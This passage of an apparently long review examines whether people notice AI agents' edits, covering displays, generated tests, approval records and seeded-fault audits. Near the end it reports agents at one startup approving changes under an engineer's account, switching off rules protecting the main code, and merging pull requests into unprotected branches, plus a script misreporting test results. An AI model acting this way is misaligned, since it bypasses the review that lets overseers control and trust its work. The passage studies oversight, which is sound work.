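Across the four tasks, animation reduced the average error by about 60%. (Wu and Masson report 153% because they divide the same reduction by the smaller, animated error.) Participants also felt about 1.1 points more confident in their answers on a five-point scale.

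This is good evidence that people judge the extent of an AI's edits better with coloured animation than with an unmarked response. But no condition showed a still page with the changes marked in red and green, so we can't conclude that animation is better than a diff. The colours alone might have produced the whole improvement. A further experiment could separate the effects of colour and movement by comparing four displays: coloured and moving, coloured and still, moving without colour, and unmarked.

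Participants could also count changed words correctly without understanding what the changes meant.

In another experiment by Wu and Masson, participants rated how confident they were that the AI had followed an instruction. Confidence was 0.62 points higher on a five-point scale with animation, and Wu and Masson treat this as better checking. But every response in the experiment followed the instruction, so the result would have been the same if animation only made people trust the AI more.

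Letting a model choose what to animate adds another risk, because viewers would be most likely to miss the alterations it fails to animate. Wu and Masson's automatic version used a language model to match parts of the prompt with parts of the response. When they checked the animations it proposed for altered text, 62% were right. They consider the others mostly pointless rather than misleading. Their accuracy measure doesn't count alterations that the model failed to animate.

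### Tests beside the diff

A test can reveal the effect of an edit even when the edit looks harmless. For example, a test that expects 2¼ hours of pay for 2 hours and 10 minutes of overtime would fail under the new rounding rule.

*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied whether automatically generated tests help reviewers. Eighteen graduate students in software engineering reviewed changes to agents' "skills", the reusable instructions and code that some agents rewrite as they learn. Each student judged whether 60 changes preserved what the skill could already do, for a total of 1,080 judgements.

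Students saw some changes as a diff alone, some as a diff with three traces of the agent's work, and some as a diff with generated tests and their results. The tests drew on the skill's past successes and failures. Each checked either the agent's answer or its steps, such as whether it removed duplicates before ranking search results. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and used a separate audit to establish which changes were harmful.

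| | Diff alone | Diff and traces | Diff and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes flagged | 57.3% | 68.0% | 85.1% |
| Harmful changes accepted | 18.0% | 12.1% | 7.4% |
| Harmless changes flagged | 24.6% | 15.9% | 6.8% |
| Harmless changes accepted | 52.1% | 66.2% | 84.1% |
| Median time per judgement | 95.2 seconds | 82.7 seconds | 61.4 seconds |

Something is wrong or missing in these percentages. A student either flagged a harmful change or accepted it, so the top two rows should add up to 100%, but they add up to 75.3%, 80.1% and 92.5%. The rows for harmless changes also add up to less than 100%. The figures can't be shares of all judgements either, since each column would then add up to 100%.

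If the gaps are missing answers, students flagged between 57% and 82% of the harmful changes with the diff alone and between 85% and 93% with tests, depending on what the missing answers were. The false alarm rate was between 25% and 48% with the diff alone and between 7% and 16% with tests. Students did better with tests even in the least favourable case, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

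It's also unclear whether the students noticed more in the diff or just followed the test results. Yi and colleagues ran their software on the collection these changes came from. Using the tests, it missed 11% of harmful changes and wrongly blocked 8% of harmless ones. A student who copied the software's answers without reading the diff would have done about as well as the students with tests, and would have finished quickly.

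Relying on test results can be reasonable when the tests are reliable, but reviewers who do so can miss problems in changes the tests don't cover, as with the payroll tests and the new rounding. Researchers could include harmful changes that pass every test. If reviewers given test results caught fewer of those changes than reviewers given only the diff, the passing results would be making them less careful.

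### Warnings, checks and lists of changes

InkSync marks every edit the AI suggests and adds a warning to edits that introduce new information. The writer can accept or dismiss each edit, or ask for search queries to help check it. Once the document is finished, a separate audit view highlights the AI's text so someone can check it again.

To test warnings and help with checking, Laban and colleagues asked 35 people to adapt travel agency emails using a chatbot instructed to insert subtle factual errors into about half of its suggestions. Without either feature, participants kept 23.4% of the inaccurate edits out of their emails. With both, they kept out 43.5%. When a participant also audited the finished email, editing and auditing together prevented or detected 73% of the errors.

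The 43.5% is the share of bad edits that participants rejected, not the size of the improvement. The average number of bad edits accepted per email fell by about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.7.

Practice may explain some of that improvement. The study lists the task without warnings before the task with them. If everyone worked in that order, participants had already encountered the chatbot's errors before the warnings appeared. In the experiment with silent defects in Python code, people also did much better in the second round, without any new tool.

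The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A warning about new information appears on true and false statements alike, so it could lead people to reject more of both. To find out, researchers would need to count how many accurate edits participants rejected with and without the warnings.

The warnings added some time. Participants spent an average of 44 seconds on each check, which is manageable for a few restaurant recommendations but not for every line of a long report.

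Another option is a separate list of changes, such as CHEX, which Smallman and St. John designed for military monitoring displays. It recorded changes in a table as they happened. A similar table could let the payroll team member who returns on Monday see what changed without opening six files, provided that each row described the change and didn't just name the file.

### AI patches and comments during review

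Displays that add AI suggestions to a review give people more to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials of such a display at Meta. When a reviewer commented on a colleague's code, an AI tool proposed a patch to address the comment.

In the trial that showed these patches to reviewers, changes spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviewers' own viewing time rose by 6.7% according to the results table, although the text gives 5.5%. Engineers said they felt they had to check the AI's patch before approving the change. The researchers then ran another trial in which the patches were collapsed for reviewers, who could still open them. None of the three measures of review time rose significantly, and authors accepted about as many patches as before.

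Meta called these safety trials, but the safety measures were all measures of time, so they don't show whether reviewers noticed more or fewer faults. Reviewers may have spent the extra minutes in the earlier trial catching bad patches, in which case collapsing the patches saved time by removing a useful check. Or they may have been duplicating work that the authors did anyway.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) examined what people found in an experiment on AI-written review comments. In it, 29 professional developers reviewed code in three ways: without help, starting from a review by ChatGPT, or starting from a review that listed all the major problems. The researchers wrote the last review themselves and used ChatGPT to make it sound AI-generated.

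According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), ChatGPT's reviews increased the number of minor problems developers found but not the number of serious ones, and didn't make developers more confident. Developers kept an average of 89% of the problems ChatGPT raised, but they saved no time because they had to check the comments.

The table compares these designs on the measures that matter for noticing.

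| Design | Catches | False alarms | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured animation, compared with an unmarked response | Average error in counting text changes fell from 7.8 to 1.9 | Not separated from misses | Kept equal | Rose by 1.1 points out of 5 |
| Generated tests, compared with the diff alone | Rose, by an uncertain amount | Fell, by an uncertain amount | Fell from 95 to 61 seconds | Matched accuracy more closely |
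| InkSync's warnings and checks | Rose from 23% to 44% | No figure | 44 seconds per check | No comparison |
| ChatGPT's review comments | More minor problems, no more serious ones | No figure | No saving | No gain |
| AI patches shown to reviewers at Meta | No figure | No figure | 5.5% longer in review | No figure |

Only the study of generated tests reports catches and false alarms separately, and its percentages don't add up. For the other designs, we can't calculate d′ or tell how much people got better at spotting faults and how much they became more willing to object. We also can't rank the rows against each other, because the tasks range from counting corrected words to finding serious bugs.

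### Attention to unmarked changes

Any display that marks some changes and not others may draw attention away from the unmarked ones. In the experiment with ChatGPT's reviews, developers who received an automated review concentrated on the places it mentioned, which is part of this effect. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI reviewer in industry, worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

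Neither finding shows that people missed faults they would otherwise have caught. People who look longer at one place usually look less at another, but the code they looked at less may have contained nothing important.

The effect could be harmful if the AI's comments point to the wrong kind of problem. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) categorized 2,000 comments written by Meta's existing AI reviewer. About 31% were about best practices and standards, compared with 7% of human reviewers' comments. Only 2% were about security, compared with 19% of the human comments.

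Meta built Spotlight, which selects a few regions of an AI-assisted diff for people to examine closely. A language model first proposes regions, then a second pass by a language model discards those that seem wrong or unimportant. The researchers tested it on 298 diffs, and human reviewers had pointed out at least one problem in 208 of them.

| Result on the 208 diffs with a known problem | Existing AI reviewer | Spotlight |
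|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged that the diff needed a comment | 23.9% | 58.2% |
| Put one of its top five findings on a real defect | 3.0% | 9.8% |

Spotlight did better on both measures, but in about nine out of ten of these diffs, none of its top five findings was on a known defect. It may have found real problems that the human reviewers had missed, but the measures would not count them.

Spotlight also seems to flag more diffs in general. If the published scores are simple averages, they imply that it flagged about 38% of the diffs without a known problem, compared with about 5% for the existing reviewer. Some of its higher catch rate would then come from a lower threshold for flagging.

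No reviewers took part in this test, so it measures where the software pointed and not what people noticed. How much a wrong pointer matters depends on how it changes people's reading. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of faults without highlights. With highlights, they catch 70% of the faults that the software marks and 30% of those it doesn't. If it marks a share p of the faults, the overall catch rate is

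0.7p + 0.3(1 − p).

This exceeds 40% only if the software marks more than a quarter of the faults. If it marked 10%, reviewers would catch 34% overall, which is worse than having no highlights. In general, highlights help when

p > (b − u) ÷ (m − u),

where b is the catch rate without highlights, m the rate for marked faults and u the rate for unmarked ones. If highlights don't lower attention elsewhere, u equals b and even a rather inaccurate tool helps.

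Meta combines Spotlight with a "drift" score, which compares what the developer wanted with what the agent did. The score penalises risky edits that nobody requested, so it could flag an edit like the overtime line. The researchers compared successive versions of 193 diffs. Drift fell by about 5.8 points more, on a 100-point scale, when diff authors saw the score. But they chose whether to use the interface that displayed it, and the evidence for a difference was borderline. Those who removed an unrequested edit may also have known about it already and removed it only because of the score.

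Under Meta's new process, some authors can merge a change without a colleague's prior approval if drift is low and Spotlight highlights nothing. Faults that Spotlight misses are then more serious, because a second person may never look at the change.

The three-group comparison suggested for summaries would also work for highlights. One group would see only the diff's usual red and green, another would also see the overtime line highlighted, and the third would see highlights only on other lines. Some highlights should fall on harmless lines so researchers can also count false alarms.

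A version of this test for InkSync would need to include deletions. InkSync warns users about edits that add information, so it might not warn them if an edit removed the rule that a manager must approve long overtime. Its audit view highlights AI text that is still in the document, so it can't highlight a deleted rule.

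## What ordinary work can reveal about noticing

A team that starts highlighting agents' edits will want to know whether its reviewers now notice more, but it can't run an experiment every week. It already has records of which files people opened, how long a diff stayed on the screen, what they wrote about it and what they later undid. Most of these records, though, could come from a reviewer who noticed an agent's change to overtime rounding or from one who didn't.

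### Signs in logs and repositories

| Sign | Stage it can show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer opened the helper file | Display | She wanted another part of the file, and the overtime line never came into view |
| The diff stayed open for ten minutes | Display, perhaps looking | She took a phone call or puzzled over the date code |
| She asked why overtime now rounds down | Understanding | An AI reviewer drafted the question |
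| She edited the overtime line | Locating, and probably judging | A formatting tool changed it, or an agent did so under her account |
| She reverted the whole change | Judging that something was wrong | The date fix failed, and the old rounding came back along with the old dates |
| An employee reported wrong pay after she had approved the change | None for certain | She missed the line, or she read it and thought it was right |

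*Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) describes a typical logging tool for a code editor, which records when a file becomes active or inactive and when someone inserts, deletes, copies or pastes text. Such a log could show that the helper file was active for two minutes, but not whether the overtime line was on the screen. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which analyses two years of editor logs, calls this kind of data noisy and uses the number of typed characters as a stand-in for productivity. The experiment with silent defects suggested that typing is a poor measure of noticing.

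Logs are better at ruling out noticing than at confirming it. If nobody opened the helper file in any program, the reviewer almost certainly didn't see the overtime line. If a 400-line diff was open for five seconds, she didn't read it there. Long viewing times are harder to interpret. Even in the laboratory, participants spent some of the extra time repairing faults.

Edits to an agent's work seem to be stronger evidence, but it can be hard to tell who made them. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that developers had added commits (saved sets of changes) to 4,339 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 64%. It counted every commit without a recognised agent marker as a developer's, though agents don't always leave one. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) report in *Who Finishes the Job?* that OpenAI's Codex commits under its user's name and almost never marks its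 work. A developer's commit also shows attention only to the lines it changes, so someone who tidied the date code may never have looked at the overtime code.

### What an approval records

Someone who approves a change without comment may have spent an hour reading it carefully or not read it at all. When agents can use people's accounts, the approval may not even have come from a person. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of his own company, Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main code, not counting automatic updates by a bot. Every change had a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account.

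Manji made some of those decisions himself and left others to agents, but neither he nor GitHub, the site that hosts the code, recorded which, so the 71 approvals don't show whether a person looked at the changes.

The other 192 changes were approved from the two other engineers' accounts. One of these engineers told Manji that review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks their findings and the text. On 14 October, an engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Reviews of that length don't prove close reading, and the records can't show how closely anyone checked these eight changes.

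An approval can also hide a fault that the reviewer noticed. The engineer who uses review agents approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

Approval counts are misleading too. In under three weeks, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI because the code changed after the reviewer approved it. In 29 of them, the update only brought in the latest version of the main code. One engineer described re-approving an unchanged diff as "close to zero effort".

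### Comments on agents' and people's work

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines review comments on GitHub. Of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had any comment from a person. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, the agents' were slightly more likely to have a recorded review, so these figures don't show that people neglect agents' work in particular.

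Duma and colleagues used keyword rules to sort people's comments. A comment that names an AI tool and gives it an instruction counts as steering an agent, and a command to a test or build system counts as automation. Everything else counts as human review. In a hand check of 800 comments, the rules had classified 96.5% correctly.

| In the same repositories | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
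|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Had a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Had a comment from a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only people commented, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| People's comments that steered an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| People's comments classed as human review | 65.5% | 93.6% |

People took part about equally often in agents' and people's pull requests, but in different ways. The published counts work out to about 43 human-review comments per 100 agent pull requests, compared with 74 per 100 of people's. Differences in the size or difficulty of the changes could explain some of this gap, because Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for them.

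The categories also don't match the stages of noticing. "LGTM" ("looks good to me") counts as human review, though someone could write it without opening the diff. If a payroll reviewer wrote "@copilot fix the overtime rounding", her comment would count as steering an agent, although it shows that she noticed the change. To study noticing, researchers would need to sort comments by whether they mention something specific in the diff.

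A lack of comments is equally ambiguous. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests without comment even though the changes made the code considerably more complex. The maintainers may have missed the added complexity, or seen it and decided that the feature was worth it. Duma and colleagues count every pull request without comments as unreviewed, but acknowledge that some may have been approved silently.

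### What developers do and what they report

Direct observation can fill some of these gaps. Kumar and colleagues analysed recordings of developers' screens and speech as they worked. When the agent had changed code, developers then read the diff 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31% of the time. They followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts, and for 23% of prompts they followed it live but checked neither the diff nor the explanation afterwards. However, "following live" included waiting for the agent to finish, so these figures don't show how much developers took in.

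In a questionnaire afterwards, the developers ranked detailed explanations of code changes as the agent's least important feature, though they had read them nearly a third of the time. Some complained that the agent wrote too much. One overlooked a link in a long response and then searched the web for it.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 others for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. ("Vibe coding" means trusting an agent's code instead of reviewing it carefully.) The researchers conclude that experienced developers "validate all agentic outputs", but their observations support this only if watching the program run counts as validation.

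Nine of the 13, all working within their expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made, and one wrote the code himself. The other three had unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and checked what the program did. A payroll developer who validated the agent's work this way, by checking a few payslips with whole hours of overtime, would have learned nothing about the new rounding.

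Both studies may overstate how much developers usually check, because a researcher was watching. The engineers at Bashi AI did not fully agree that they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests, rating their agreement at 3 and 4 out of 5.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Respondents said that when they were unsure about a change, they were more likely to withhold approval if AI wrote it than if a person did. The GitHub comments show no obvious extra caution toward AI-written changes. Both findings can be true because the two studies cover different people, and a reviewer can withhold approval without commenting.

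### Faults found after approval

An escaped fault is one found only after the reviewer has approved the change. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues reported the well-known figure that 54% of code reviews at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, missed bugs. They studied changes from 2013, long before coding agents, and linked 15,188 of 28,127 reviews to changes that later seemed to need a bug fix.

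They found these changes with a method called SZZ. For each bug fix, SZZ finds the earlier change that last touched the lines the fix removed or replaced. It marks that change as the source of the bug, unless the change came after the bug report. If the payroll team later restored the old rounding, SZZ would trace the replaced line to the agent's change.

The 54% may well be too high. Mozilla's tracker contained requests for new features as well as bug reports, and Kononenko and colleagues treated every entry as a bug. A developer who rewrote a correct line to add a feature could make the earlier change look faulty. In a hand check, 9% of the changes that SZZ picked out were wrongly identified because the later fix had altered only comments, blank lines or formatting at that place in the code. But SZZ also misses some faults, because it can't trace a fix that only adds lines.

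Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide the nearest current counterpart. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% were followed within 30 days by a bug fix to at least one of the same files. The share fell to 4.5% when counting only fixes that the researchers and a language model judged to have corrected that particular change. In the same repositories over the same period, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may do better.

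The newer study followed merged changes for only 30 days, whether or not anyone had reviewed them, and used a much stricter rule for linking a fix to a change. The drop from 54% to 4.5% therefore doesn't mean that reviewers have become twelve times better.

Neither percentage is a catch rate. Suppose one team's agent makes 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and reviewers get 15 of the faults corrected before approval. Another team's agent makes 100 changes, five of them faulty, and reviewers catch none. Five faults escape on each team, but the catch rates are 75% and 0%. A team therefore needs to record the faults that reviewers catch as well as those they miss. Even then, faults that nobody finds will make the reviewers look better than they are.

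Comments and reviewing time aren't good substitutes for this record. At Mozilla, reviewers who commented more were slightly more likely to have missed bugs. When agent pull requests were compared within the same repository, one with ten times as many review comments and similar entries had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Time under review made no reliable difference. Difficult changes probably get more discussion and contain more faults. Mozilla's reviewers missed more bugs when they had more reviews waiting, and fewer when more people joined the discussion. The measured factors together explained only about 13% of the variation.

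Reverts usually come sooner than bug reports, but they have similar problems. About 6.3% of the Mozilla commits were back-outs, which undo changes already in the code. A back-out can follow a failed automated test, so it doesn't always mean a person noticed something.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal by Chan and others that organisations study each defect together with the review it received. For the overtime fault, the team could check whether the reviewer had opened the helper file and ask whether she remembered the line.

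### Projected threats in airport X-rays

Airports measure catch rates during real work by planting targets. In threat image projection, software occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners know that this happens, but not when. They clear or flag each bag as usual.

Screeners get feedback straight away. When a screener flags a bag with a projected threat, she sees a message that the threat was artificial, and the software removes it so that she can check the real bag. If she clears the bag, she sees a message that she missed a projected threat. If she flags a bag with no projected threat, staff treat it as a real suspicion.

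Managers can then calculate catch rates for each screener and each type of threat. False alarms are harder to count, because a bag without a projected threat may still contain something that needs checking. The catch rate for projected threats may also differ from the rate for real ones. Screeners can learn to recognise the stored images, and regular projections make threats less rare, when people tend to miss rare targets.

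Scoring one person reliably takes many projected threats. For a screener who catches about 80%, the margin of error falls to five percentage points only after about 250 of them. That is feasible for someone who sees hundreds of bags in a shift. A code reviewer who got one seeded fault a month would need about 20 years to reach that number, and ten reviewers together would need two. A software team can therefore measure its reviewers as a group, but it shouldn't rank them individually.

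### Seeding faults in live software and documents

Unlike a projected gun, which exists only on the screen, a fault seeded in payroll code could affect someone's payslip. The safest approach is to show the fault only in the reviewer's copy of the change and never put it in the version the team will merge. She can run the code in a disposable copy. After she submits her decision, the review software should reveal the fault, remove it and prompt her to decide again on the real change, blocking the merge until she does.

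The team also needs a separate check before release, because automatic safeguards can fail. At Bashi AI, a merge script recorded four changes as passing their tests when three had failed and the fourth had not been tested before the merge. Agents there also switched off the rules that protected the main code, and another time one agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected branches in 58 seconds. The agents should therefore have no control over the check that searches the release for seeded faults.

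Documents carry an extra risk because people copy from drafts. A manager might quote a seeded budget figure in an email before the reviewer has finished. The seeded copy should go only to the reviewer, with sharing and copying switched off, and it should expire automatically in case she never finishes the review.

Reviewers should consent beforehand. They can agree to receive a few seeded faults over the next six months without knowing which changes will contain them. Knowing about the faults may make them more careful than usual, so the results may somewhat overstate how much they normally notice. They should also know who will see their scores. If misses could affect their pay, they might start objecting to everything.

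Testing people without their consent can lead to disputes, as it did with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send the kernel's maintainers deliberately flawed patches, to see whether the maintainers would accept them. The researchers said they had stepped in before any flawed patch could enter the code. The university's ethics board had decided that the study didn't count as research on human subjects.

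In April 2021, after more questionable patches arrived from the university, a senior maintainer banned its contributions. Maintainers then had to recheck hundreds of its earlier patches, most of which proved sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Their safeguard, meant to protect the code, didn't protect the reviewers' time or trust. The ban also affected people at the university who weren't involved in the experiment.

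Even with consent, seeded faults should be rare because each one takes time from real work. A reasonable starting limit is one per reviewer per month, with none in urgent fixes or just before a payroll run. Too many seeded faults could also lead a reviewer to dismiss a real fault as another test, so the team should treat every reported fault as real until the software shows that it was seeded.

A team that can't seed faults safely can ask about real changes instead. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which independent auditors pick a piece of AI research work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part, work on it stops until someone can. For the payroll team, a colleague could pick a recently approved change from the agent's log and ask the reviewer what it did to overtime. It's best to ask within a day or so of the approval,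 before she forgets.
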